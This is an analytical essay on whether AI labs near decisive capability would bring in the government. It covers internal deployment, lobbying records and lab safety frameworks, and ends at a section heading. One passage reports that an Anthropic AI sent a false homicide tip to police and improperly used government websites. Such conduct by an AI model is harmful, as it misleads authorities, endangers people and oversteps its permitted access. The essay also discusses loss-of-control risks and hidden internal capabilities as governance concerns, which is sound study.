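# Would an AI lab close to decisive capability bring in the government voluntarily?

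## What it would mean for a lab to bring in the government

In the United States, private companies build the most capable AI systems. These companies, called frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They raise the money, hire the researchers and decide when to show a new model to outsiders. By contrast, the US government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, so the officials in charge knew how far the work had progressed. If a frontier lab built a system that could outmatch rival companies and foreign states, its own staff would probably find out first, and how early officials learned of it might depend on what the company chose to tell them.

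The question became more pressing during 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and he called for a slower pace. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa ask why companies that compete for capital still make most of the decisions about speed if they think the danger is so great. "Bringing in the government" can mean anything from a phone call to a transfer of ownership, and a lab might readily make the call but refuse to give up ownership.

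### Decisive capability

A decisive capability is an AI capability that would give whoever controls it a lasting advantage over all rivals, including states. The idea draws heavily on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote his definition, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) stresses that the leader can consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

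In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. Deterrence would fail under a "strategic monopoly", for instance because AI had helped make the oceans transparent and exposed the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that a decisive military advantage would require this higher level, because a state would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

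Some researchers doubt that any single moment of this kind will come. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise the view that, if AI capability is divided into numbered levels, there is some level N at which the leader dominates everyone below, including a rival at level N−1. They think the size of the gap may matter more. A developer at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can also try to keep the gap small by stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the labs' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced states. A state that feared subjection could also sabotage or bomb a data centre. They don't consider these arguments conclusive, since AI systems that discover better training methods might still open a large lead quickly.

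If they are right about the gap, a lab cannot tell from its own model alone whether it holds a decisive capability. It also has to know how far behind its rivals are, and their best models may be as secret as its own. A government with an intelligence service may know more about foreign projects than the lab does.

It is also unclear whether anyone would notice the threshold. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, contrasts AI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, has no agreed test, and the essay argues that its effects would spread over decades as firms and institutions slowly adapted. This argument is stronger for economic effects than for cyberattacks, where one capable user may be enough. The essay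 also acknowledges that AI that improves AI could cause abrupt changes, and that early warning of such self-improvement is important.

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, advises people who predict a sudden change to name the milestone that would trigger it, and she suggests fully automated AI research as one candidate. A lab could report reaching a named milestone. Without one, it would probably face a series of smaller decisions under uncertainty, and it could put off each one by saying truthfully that it was not yet sure.

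### How a capability can stay hidden

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and collects the few cases on public record. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. More recently, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used models internally before release, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at Anthropic and GPT-5.5 at OpenAI.

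Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts it among a lab's "privileged tasks", together with generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A lab can do all of this without selling anything. It gives a finished model to its own engineers, and the model writes code and runs experiments for a successor, which then takes over the work. Meanwhile, customers use an older model, or a cheaper one that the lab has trained to imitate its best model. A six-month lag like GPT-4's would conceal much more progress if AI systems were doing most of the research.

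Labs have reasons to use research-capable models internally rather than release them. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest labour, and that a company which automated them could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Keeping the model internal also stops competitors from learning from it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what they expected. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the point, half thought labs would keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The group is small, and some participants saw pressures the other way from the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

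Regulators have little to replace the missing signals. Public scrutiny of AI mostly starts with release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares this with medicine, where a drug company must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

A lab's unreleased models can make discoveries that outsiders could not get from any product on sale. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, experts said the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

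### Five levels of involvement

A lab can bring in a government by five steps, each of which gives officials more than the one before.

1. The lab informs the government. Anthropic's disclosure about the encryption standards is an example, although the company told the public as well as officials.
2. The lab lets the government test its models. It might give the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that assesses AI systems, access to a model some weeks before release.
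3. The lab accepts the government's protection. A security agency might help to guard the model weights against foreign spies. Stix and colleagues suggest a trade of this kind, in which a lab is open about its internal systems and receives better security and access to energy in return.
4. The lab gives the government a veto. An agency could then stop it from training or releasing a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports, would let the government block models it deemed unsafe.
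5. The lab hands over control. Its weights, computers and staff come under state direction, as in the government project that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has forecast.

Some arrangements that look like state involvement fall outside these levels. Anthropic has promised to host embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They are not officials, so hosting them brings in the government only if they report to it. Government shareholdings are also a doubtful case. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Kalash wants such stakes to be passive, with voting rights capped or suspended. A passive stake would give the government a share of the profits but no say over training runs.

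A lab could bring in the government at the first level but not at the fifth, because a lab that informs officials still makes every decision itself. Even a lab that supports a government veto may not support a handover. Amodei's five legislative principles cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the frontier. None of them would give the state ownership or daily direction of the work, and in the same essay Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

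The levels also affect one another, because officials who know about a dangerous model can seek legal powers over it. A lab that strongly objects to the fifth level therefore has some reason to hesitate at the first.

### Degrees of voluntariness

A lab brings in the government voluntarily when it has no legal duty to do so and faces no credible threat of being forced to. In the clearest case, a lab discovers a capability that no law covers and contacts an agency about it without being asked.

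A company can also make the government an offer to avoid being compelled. Kalash describes a small public stake as "political insurance", because giving up some equity may cost a company less than punitive regulation, antitrust action or a forced break-up. No explicit threat is needed, as long as the company expects something worse if it offers nothing.

Consent under threat is the least voluntary kind. Officials might tell a lab that they will use export controls or emergency powers unless it lets the government in, and the lab then signs an agreement. On paper, this agreement could look the same as one the lab offered freely. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to know what the lab would have done without the threat, and companies seldom record that.

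Many real cases are only partly voluntary. On 29 September 2026 several labs signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. The accord is voluntary in law, but the administration they signed it with could have sought stricter rules. California's SB 53 has also made part of the first level compulsory by requiring some reporting to regulators on internal use. An executive order of June 2026 lets US agencies designate models for their cyber capabilities. Chinese firms probably have less say over whether the state comes in at all, because their state already pursues AI infrastructure as what Kalash calls an industrial and geopolitical project.

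A lab that invites the government in is acting voluntarily even if it does so because it expects protection, contracts or rules that hurt its competitors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No lab has yet faced the actual case, so all the evidence is indirect.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements and lobbying | What a lab says it would accept, and which rules it works for or against | Words cost little, and a lab can abandon them |
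| Company policies and laws | What a lab has promised and what it owes | Companies can rewrite policies, and obedience to a law reveals little about free choice |
| National security contracts | What access a lab has granted with money at stake | Terms for existing models may not extend to an unreleased one |
| Conduct in 2026 | What a lab did when caution had a price | The stakes were lower than they would be with a decisive capability |
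| Words of founders and staff | How the people involved think about power and the state | People change their minds, and most staff do not make the decision |
| Incentives | Which choice would pay, whoever runs the lab | Leaders sometimes act against their interests |
| Historical cases | What inventors did with technology that states wanted | The technologies and the organizations differed |
| Scenarios and forecasts | How events might plausibly unfold | The writers' assumptions shape the result |

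Statements are the most common kind and among the weakest. Amodei has asked more than once for governments to have the power to block dangerous systems. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block*, reported one such call in June, five months before the legislative outline. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the later plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large labs can afford and small ones cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Amodei may be sincere despite the commercial motive, but a calculating company could publish the same essay as a sincere one, so outsiders cannot tell from the essay alone which kind Anthropic is.

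Promises are more informative when someone can check them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give 20 per cent of its secured computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let in embedded evaluators but have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property. This concern for secrecy would matter far more for a decisive capability.

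Contracts and conduct require more sacrifice from a lab, so they deserve more weight. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its makers intend). In a close race, this is a real sacrifice. But Anthropic chose the delay, set its length and could end it, so the delay is stronger evidence that a lab will give up time for caution than that it would let a government decide.

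## What labs have publicly asked of government, and what they have lobbied for

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked governments for more oversight several times since 2023. Some requests were only for incident reports, while others would have let officials block a model. Over the same years, labs and their executives worked against several laws that would have imposed milder requirements.

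### OpenAI: from licences to a government stake

In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Less than a week later, he and two colleagues proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI's initial request was near the top of the five levels of government involvement, because an agency that can refuse a licence holds a veto.

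Two years later, Altman opposed the same idea, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for the American lead. By then, OpenAI's rivals had caught up, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, and a new administration wanted fewer rules. These may be good reasons for him to change his mind, but the reversal also suggests that a lab may stop asking for a government veto when the competition changes.

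In March 2026, Altman said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Futurism reported that he had thought so for a long time, but that he said it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. A government project would be a handover, the fifth level. However, Altman was giving an opinion and made no offer. He did not name an agency that should receive OpenAI's model weights or a capability that would lead him to give them up.

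Altman was also speaking under some pressure. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Department of Defense, and people in the industry had begun to talk about nationalization. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would provoke nationalization if they took people's jobs and refused to work with the military. On the podcast *Hard Fork*, the journalist Casey Newton said that Altman did not want the government to take over the AI companies, at least for now, and that an agreement with OpenAI might relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

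In June, Altman described a different future in *Built for broad benefit*, written with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that they did not want a few companies, governments or individuals to hold concentrated power, a position that is hard to reconcile with a single government project. They asked for an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow them down when necessary. *Built for broad benefit* also set out OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki expected that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They did not make building the automated researcher conditional on the new organization.

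News outlets reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company (for example, Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Hill and Menke explain in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* ("The sovereign wealth fund the United States needs") that Altman wants Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI each to give the government 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion in all. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, its contribution would be worth $70 billion, less than a tenth of the total.

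The shares would go into a fund that could pay its returns to Americans, as Alaska does with its oil fund. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, note that the plan is preliminary and would probably need the approval of Congress. The government already bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025, and received no seat on the board. Trump said "I might" when asked whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A stake could weaken oversight, because the Treasury would lose money whenever a regulator held one of the companies back.

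There are also signs that the plan is meant to prevent something worse, as Kalash's phrase "political insurance" implies. Trump had already said in June that officials would look into public holdings in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50 per cent tax on AI companies' shares, and 5 per cent is a small concession by comparison.

On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was also calling for mandatory national safety rules. Pachocki, one of the company's leaders, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Such rules would take some decisions away from the lab, though how many depends on whether it would have to file a report or obtain a permit.

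### Anthropic: from transparency to a power to block models

Anthropic first supported laws that make labs disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains why the company did not ask for more at first. He writes that nobody knew yet which dangers would appear first, and that a law written too early could require a lot of effort and still miss them. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up most of the work.

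Amodei changed his position after the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its deployment. He wanted this power limited to the four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism.

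The Decoder reports that the legislative proposal Anthropic published with the essay would require labs to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days. Labs would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop them from choosing a lenient one. Since Amodei also wants labs to work with the government against major attackers, Anthropic's requests cover the first four levels, from informing officials to giving them a veto.

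The veto might not apply to a model that a lab kept to itself. Amodei writes mainly about blocking or reversing a release, and a lab can do automated AI research without releasing anything. Compulsory tests might alert an outsider to this research, but it is less clear that officials could then stop it. He thinks the most powerful systems may one day resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments may then need stronger measures. He doesn't say what those measures would be, even though that is the situation in which a lab would have a decisive capability. He does rule out giving either governments or companies full control of such AI, because he worries that neither could safely have it.

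*We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, went beyond individual models to the speed of the whole field. The phrase was already in use, and Amodei linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter of July 2026. His plan has three steps, and governments have a part in each:

- Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic would do so on its own, and governments should require the other labs to follow.
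- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

Amodei names METR, a private non-profit, as a possible evaluator and compares the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that getting laws through Congress takes time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

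Amodei's legislative outline of November goes furthest into a lab's internal work, because its speed limit on self-improving AI would apply whether or not the lab sold the result. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says companies that comply should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Other lab leaders welcomed the September essay but interpreted it differently. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If labs did this, a government that relied on public releases would know less than before about what they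 had.

| Date | Request | Highest level it reaches | Would it apply to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman: a licensing agency | Veto | Yes |
| May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders: an international authority | Veto, held by an international body | Yes |
| March 2026 | Altman: AGI as a government project might be better | Handover, as an opinion only | Not specified |
| June 2026 | Amodei: power to block unsafe models | Veto over deployment | Yes |
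| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki: an organization able to slow development | Veto, held jointly by many countries | Yes |
| July 2026 | Altman: a 5 per cent stake | None, since it brings money without control | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: mandatory national rules | Depends on the rules | Yes |
| September 2026 | Amodei: evaluators, then coordinated limits | Depends on how governments enforce the limits | Yes |
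| November 2026 | Amodei: legislation with a speed limit | Veto, with limits on internal work | Yes |

None of these requests offers the government control of a lab, and almost all of them would also bind the requesting lab's competitors.

### What the labs lobbied for

The gap between public requests and lobbying appeared early. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that carries much heavier duties.

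California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it came close to becoming law in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said such rules belonged at the federal level. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments to remove a proposed state agency and limit enforcement before harm occurred. It then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, and Amodei has since said he had mixed feelings about it.

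The dispute over SB 53, the milder law that California passed in 2025, was more bitter. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill. Calvin also alleged that OpenAI had used its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to target critics, including Encode, as Goldman reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026). These are one opponent's allegations. Calvin nevertheless praised some ideas in a policy paper OpenAI published in April 2026, such as auditing and incident reporting.

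A lab can accept outside audits voluntarily while opposing laws that would require them. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators into the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in the same month Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI could reply that it wants one national rule instead of fifty state rules. That position is coherent, but it leaves the company under no rule until Congress passes one.

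Much of the industry has sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, the administration issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA, on its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI.

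The frontier lab xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did the Justice Department, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. The privacy group EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Amodei, by contrast, campaigned publicly in 2025 against federal preemption of state AI laws.

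The same split appears in funding for the 2026 elections. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, took opposite sides. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, drew its money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other investors. Public First, whose donors included Amodei, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election filings that he gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections.

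Their biggest fight was over Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost the primary in June. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, also spent more over the whole campaign, with a total of more than $63 million compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. But it had the harder task, because a federal law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out, and opponents only have to keep a bill from reaching that number.

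Brockman's donations do not prove what OpenAI as a company wants. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. This suggests that a lab's staff can change what its leaders do with their money, at least once the spending is public. Most staff would not have that chance to object if the lab kept a capability secret.

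### The draft order that Trump pulled

In late May 2026, the White House was ready to sign an executive order inviting labs to show the government their most capable models before release, and had asked AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. Overnight, Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks campaigned against the draft, and Trump called off the signing. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something that "doomers" wanted (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

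The draft was voluntary, gave the government no veto, and ruled out any compulsory licence or permit. Its opponents nevertheless included two heads of frontier labs, who may have feared that a voluntary process would become compulsory in practice. Some people outside the labs thought it would, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He called the voluntarism of the order that followed a fiction, because officials could use the order to gain control over much more than security.

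Trump signed that order on 2 June. It was nearly identical to the draft, but it cut the time the government could have access to a model before other trusted partners from up to 90 days to 30. A month may be enough to test for known dangers, but it leaves officials less time to understand an unfamiliar capability or prepare for rivals who will soon have it.

The episode also shows that a chief executive who wants to involve the government may find that competitors have already persuaded the president that the process would help China. Three months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier. He may have changed his mind after serious incidents with AI agents over the summer, or he may have found an essay easier to support than an order.

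### How the government answered

The administration did not want a slowdown. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Trump also refused after Amodei's essay appeared, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By 14 September, Trump had also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Altman suggested in reply that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

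At the end of the month, the president endorsed the voluntary White House Accord. But when Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites, the White House said labs had to report such incidents and repair the damage, calling this "not optional", as VandeHei and Allen report.

Officials want to hear about incidents and will look at models that labs choose to show them, but they have refused to slow the labs down. No lab has offered the government control, so officials' response to such an offer is untested. Trump refused a slowdown because of competition with China, so a lab that reported a decisive lead over China might get a much warmer reception than one that asked for limits. It might also be ordered to go faster, which a lab that brought in the government out of fear of its own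 system would have to consider.

The refusal also makes the labs' requests weaker evidence, because a lab risks little by asking for something it is almost certain not to get. In November, however, the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill for developers of the largest models, and plans to investigate AI companies. The new version of the bill would let stricter state laws stand and add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps to build its successors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but the law firm warns that divided government makes any result uncertain. Amodei's legislative outline is somewhat stronger evidence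 than his September essay because he published it after the election, when he had a better chance of getting what he asked for.

### Sincere requests or cheap talk

A lab can sincerely want a slower race and still keep racing. Suppose two labs would both prefer to slow down together, but each would lose its customers, investors and best researchers if it slowed down alone. Each will keep going unless someone can hold the other to the same limit. A government can do that, so a worried lab in this position would ask for regulation. Axios describes executives and researchers who increasingly see the race in these terms.

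If that is the explanation, a lab should support actual bills as well as ideal ones, including bills that bind itself. Anthropic mostly does this. It backed three state transparency laws. Amodei opposed preemption and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to ask for liability. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is weaker, since it asked for less enforcement before giving the bill qualified support.

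The suspicion that Anthropic wants to shape the rules against its rivals also has some basis. In the September essay, Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the leading company would keep its lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was then telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. But the usual charge of regulatory capture fits these proposals less well, because Anthropic would apply its rules only to developers above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups. Other large labs have more to lose, as do Chinese developers, whose access to chips Amodei also wants to restrict further.

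OpenAI's record gives more support to the charge that labs ask for regulation without meaning it. Altman asked for licences and then opposed them, the company fought state audits, and its president financed opponents of regulation. The researcher Anton Leicht, whom Goldman quotes, thought the company's April policy paper was so vague that it served as cover for "regulatory nihilism". Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a United Nations office, thought the paper deserved a serious reading, although she considered OpenAI the party with the most at stake in the debate. OpenAI's call in September for mandatory national rules may mark a real change, but how it lobbies on the FRONTIER Act will be a better indication.

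Meta's and xAI's positions on rules are clearer, because their leaders opposed even a voluntary review in May. This does not prove that they would hide a decisive capability. Musk reacted calmly to Karp's warning about nationalization, replying "Good point", and a company that dislikes regulators could still call the president. Such a call would depend on a personal relationship, and the lab would decide what to say.

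A lab that sincerely asks for regulation now might still not bring in the government when it nears a decisive capability. The labs have asked for limits mainly because they cannot slow down alone while their rivals continue. A lab with a decisive lead could slow down by itself, without needing the government to restrain its rivals. It would still have that reason to involve the government only if it was unsure how far ahead it was.

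## What company policies and laws require a lab to disclose

A lab with a decisive lead might lose interest in asking for regulation, but it would still have to obey existing rules. Labs set some of these rules themselves in their safety frameworks. Laws in California and the European Union require labs to report certain things to officials, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

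Most of these rules apply when a lab releases a model or when something goes wrong. Internal deployment may involve neither.

### Promises in the labs' own frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Most precautions are internal, such as better security for the model weights or limits on who may use a model, and promises to tell a government are rarer.

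Anthropic made the most direct commitment to tell the government. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, its basic safety standard, but set no deadline. The trigger was fairly low. Anthropic applied the next standard, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when no one thought the company had a decisive capability.

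In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. It relies on published Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from the company's models, and a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work. Version 3.0 also has a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it helps compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) explains that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that Anthropic has committed to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap when a model crosses this threshold. That commitment does not by itself oblige Anthropic to contact a government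 official.

Someone at Anthropic must also decide that a model has crossed the threshold. In February, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but it acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, though the reviewers don't have to be government officials.

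The *Preparedness Framework*, one of OpenAI's two frameworks, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In the 2025 version, Critical self-improvement means roughly that AI can do all of OpenAI's research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog analysis of that version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models. The framework required the company to halt further development until it did. An internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

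OpenAI (2026) published the second framework, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. If OpenAI finds that the law requires it to report an incident, it will inform the appropriate authorities by the legal deadline. The highest level for loss of control describes a model that beats the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, which would make it a capable researcher. OpenAI may still approve such a model for internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it then records its reasons.

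Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in February 2025, comes closer to a promise about capability. The company said it would aim to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The words "aim to" and "unmitigated" give the company a lot of discretion, because the policy doesn't call for it to share anything if it believes its safeguards work. A revision in September 2025 added safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

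Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but had no category for automated research. If a model posed critical risk, Meta planned to stop development and restrict access to a few experts. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, if the company learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control, it might take steps such as immediately notifying law enforcement.

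| Framework | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | A model needs more than ASL-2 protection | A relevant US government entity | None | Anthropic decided which protection a model needed |
| Anthropic, version 3 (since February 2026) | Automated AI research triggers roadmap goals | None for this commitment | None | Anthropic can revise the policy and the roadmap |
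| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A Critical capability triggers safeguards | Internal Safety Advisory Group | None | OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are enough |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | An incident that the law makes reportable | Appropriate authorities | As the law sets | OpenAI judges whether the incident qualifies |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A critical capability with unmitigated, material risk to the public | Appropriate government authorities | None | The company only "aims" to share |
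| Meta, February 2025 | Critical risk triggers a halt | None for this measure | None | The framework covered few kinds of risk |
| xAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious harm | Law enforcement and other agencies | Immediately | Notice is one of several possible steps |

Labs can also rewrite these promises. Anthropic has published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. SB 53 limits this freedom a little by requiring large labs to follow the framework they publish under the law and to explain any material change within 30 days. But OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. Its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law, is a separate document, so California may be unable to enforce the stricter promises in it. Anthropic has likewise separated its legal compliance framework from its Responsible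 Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's Charter

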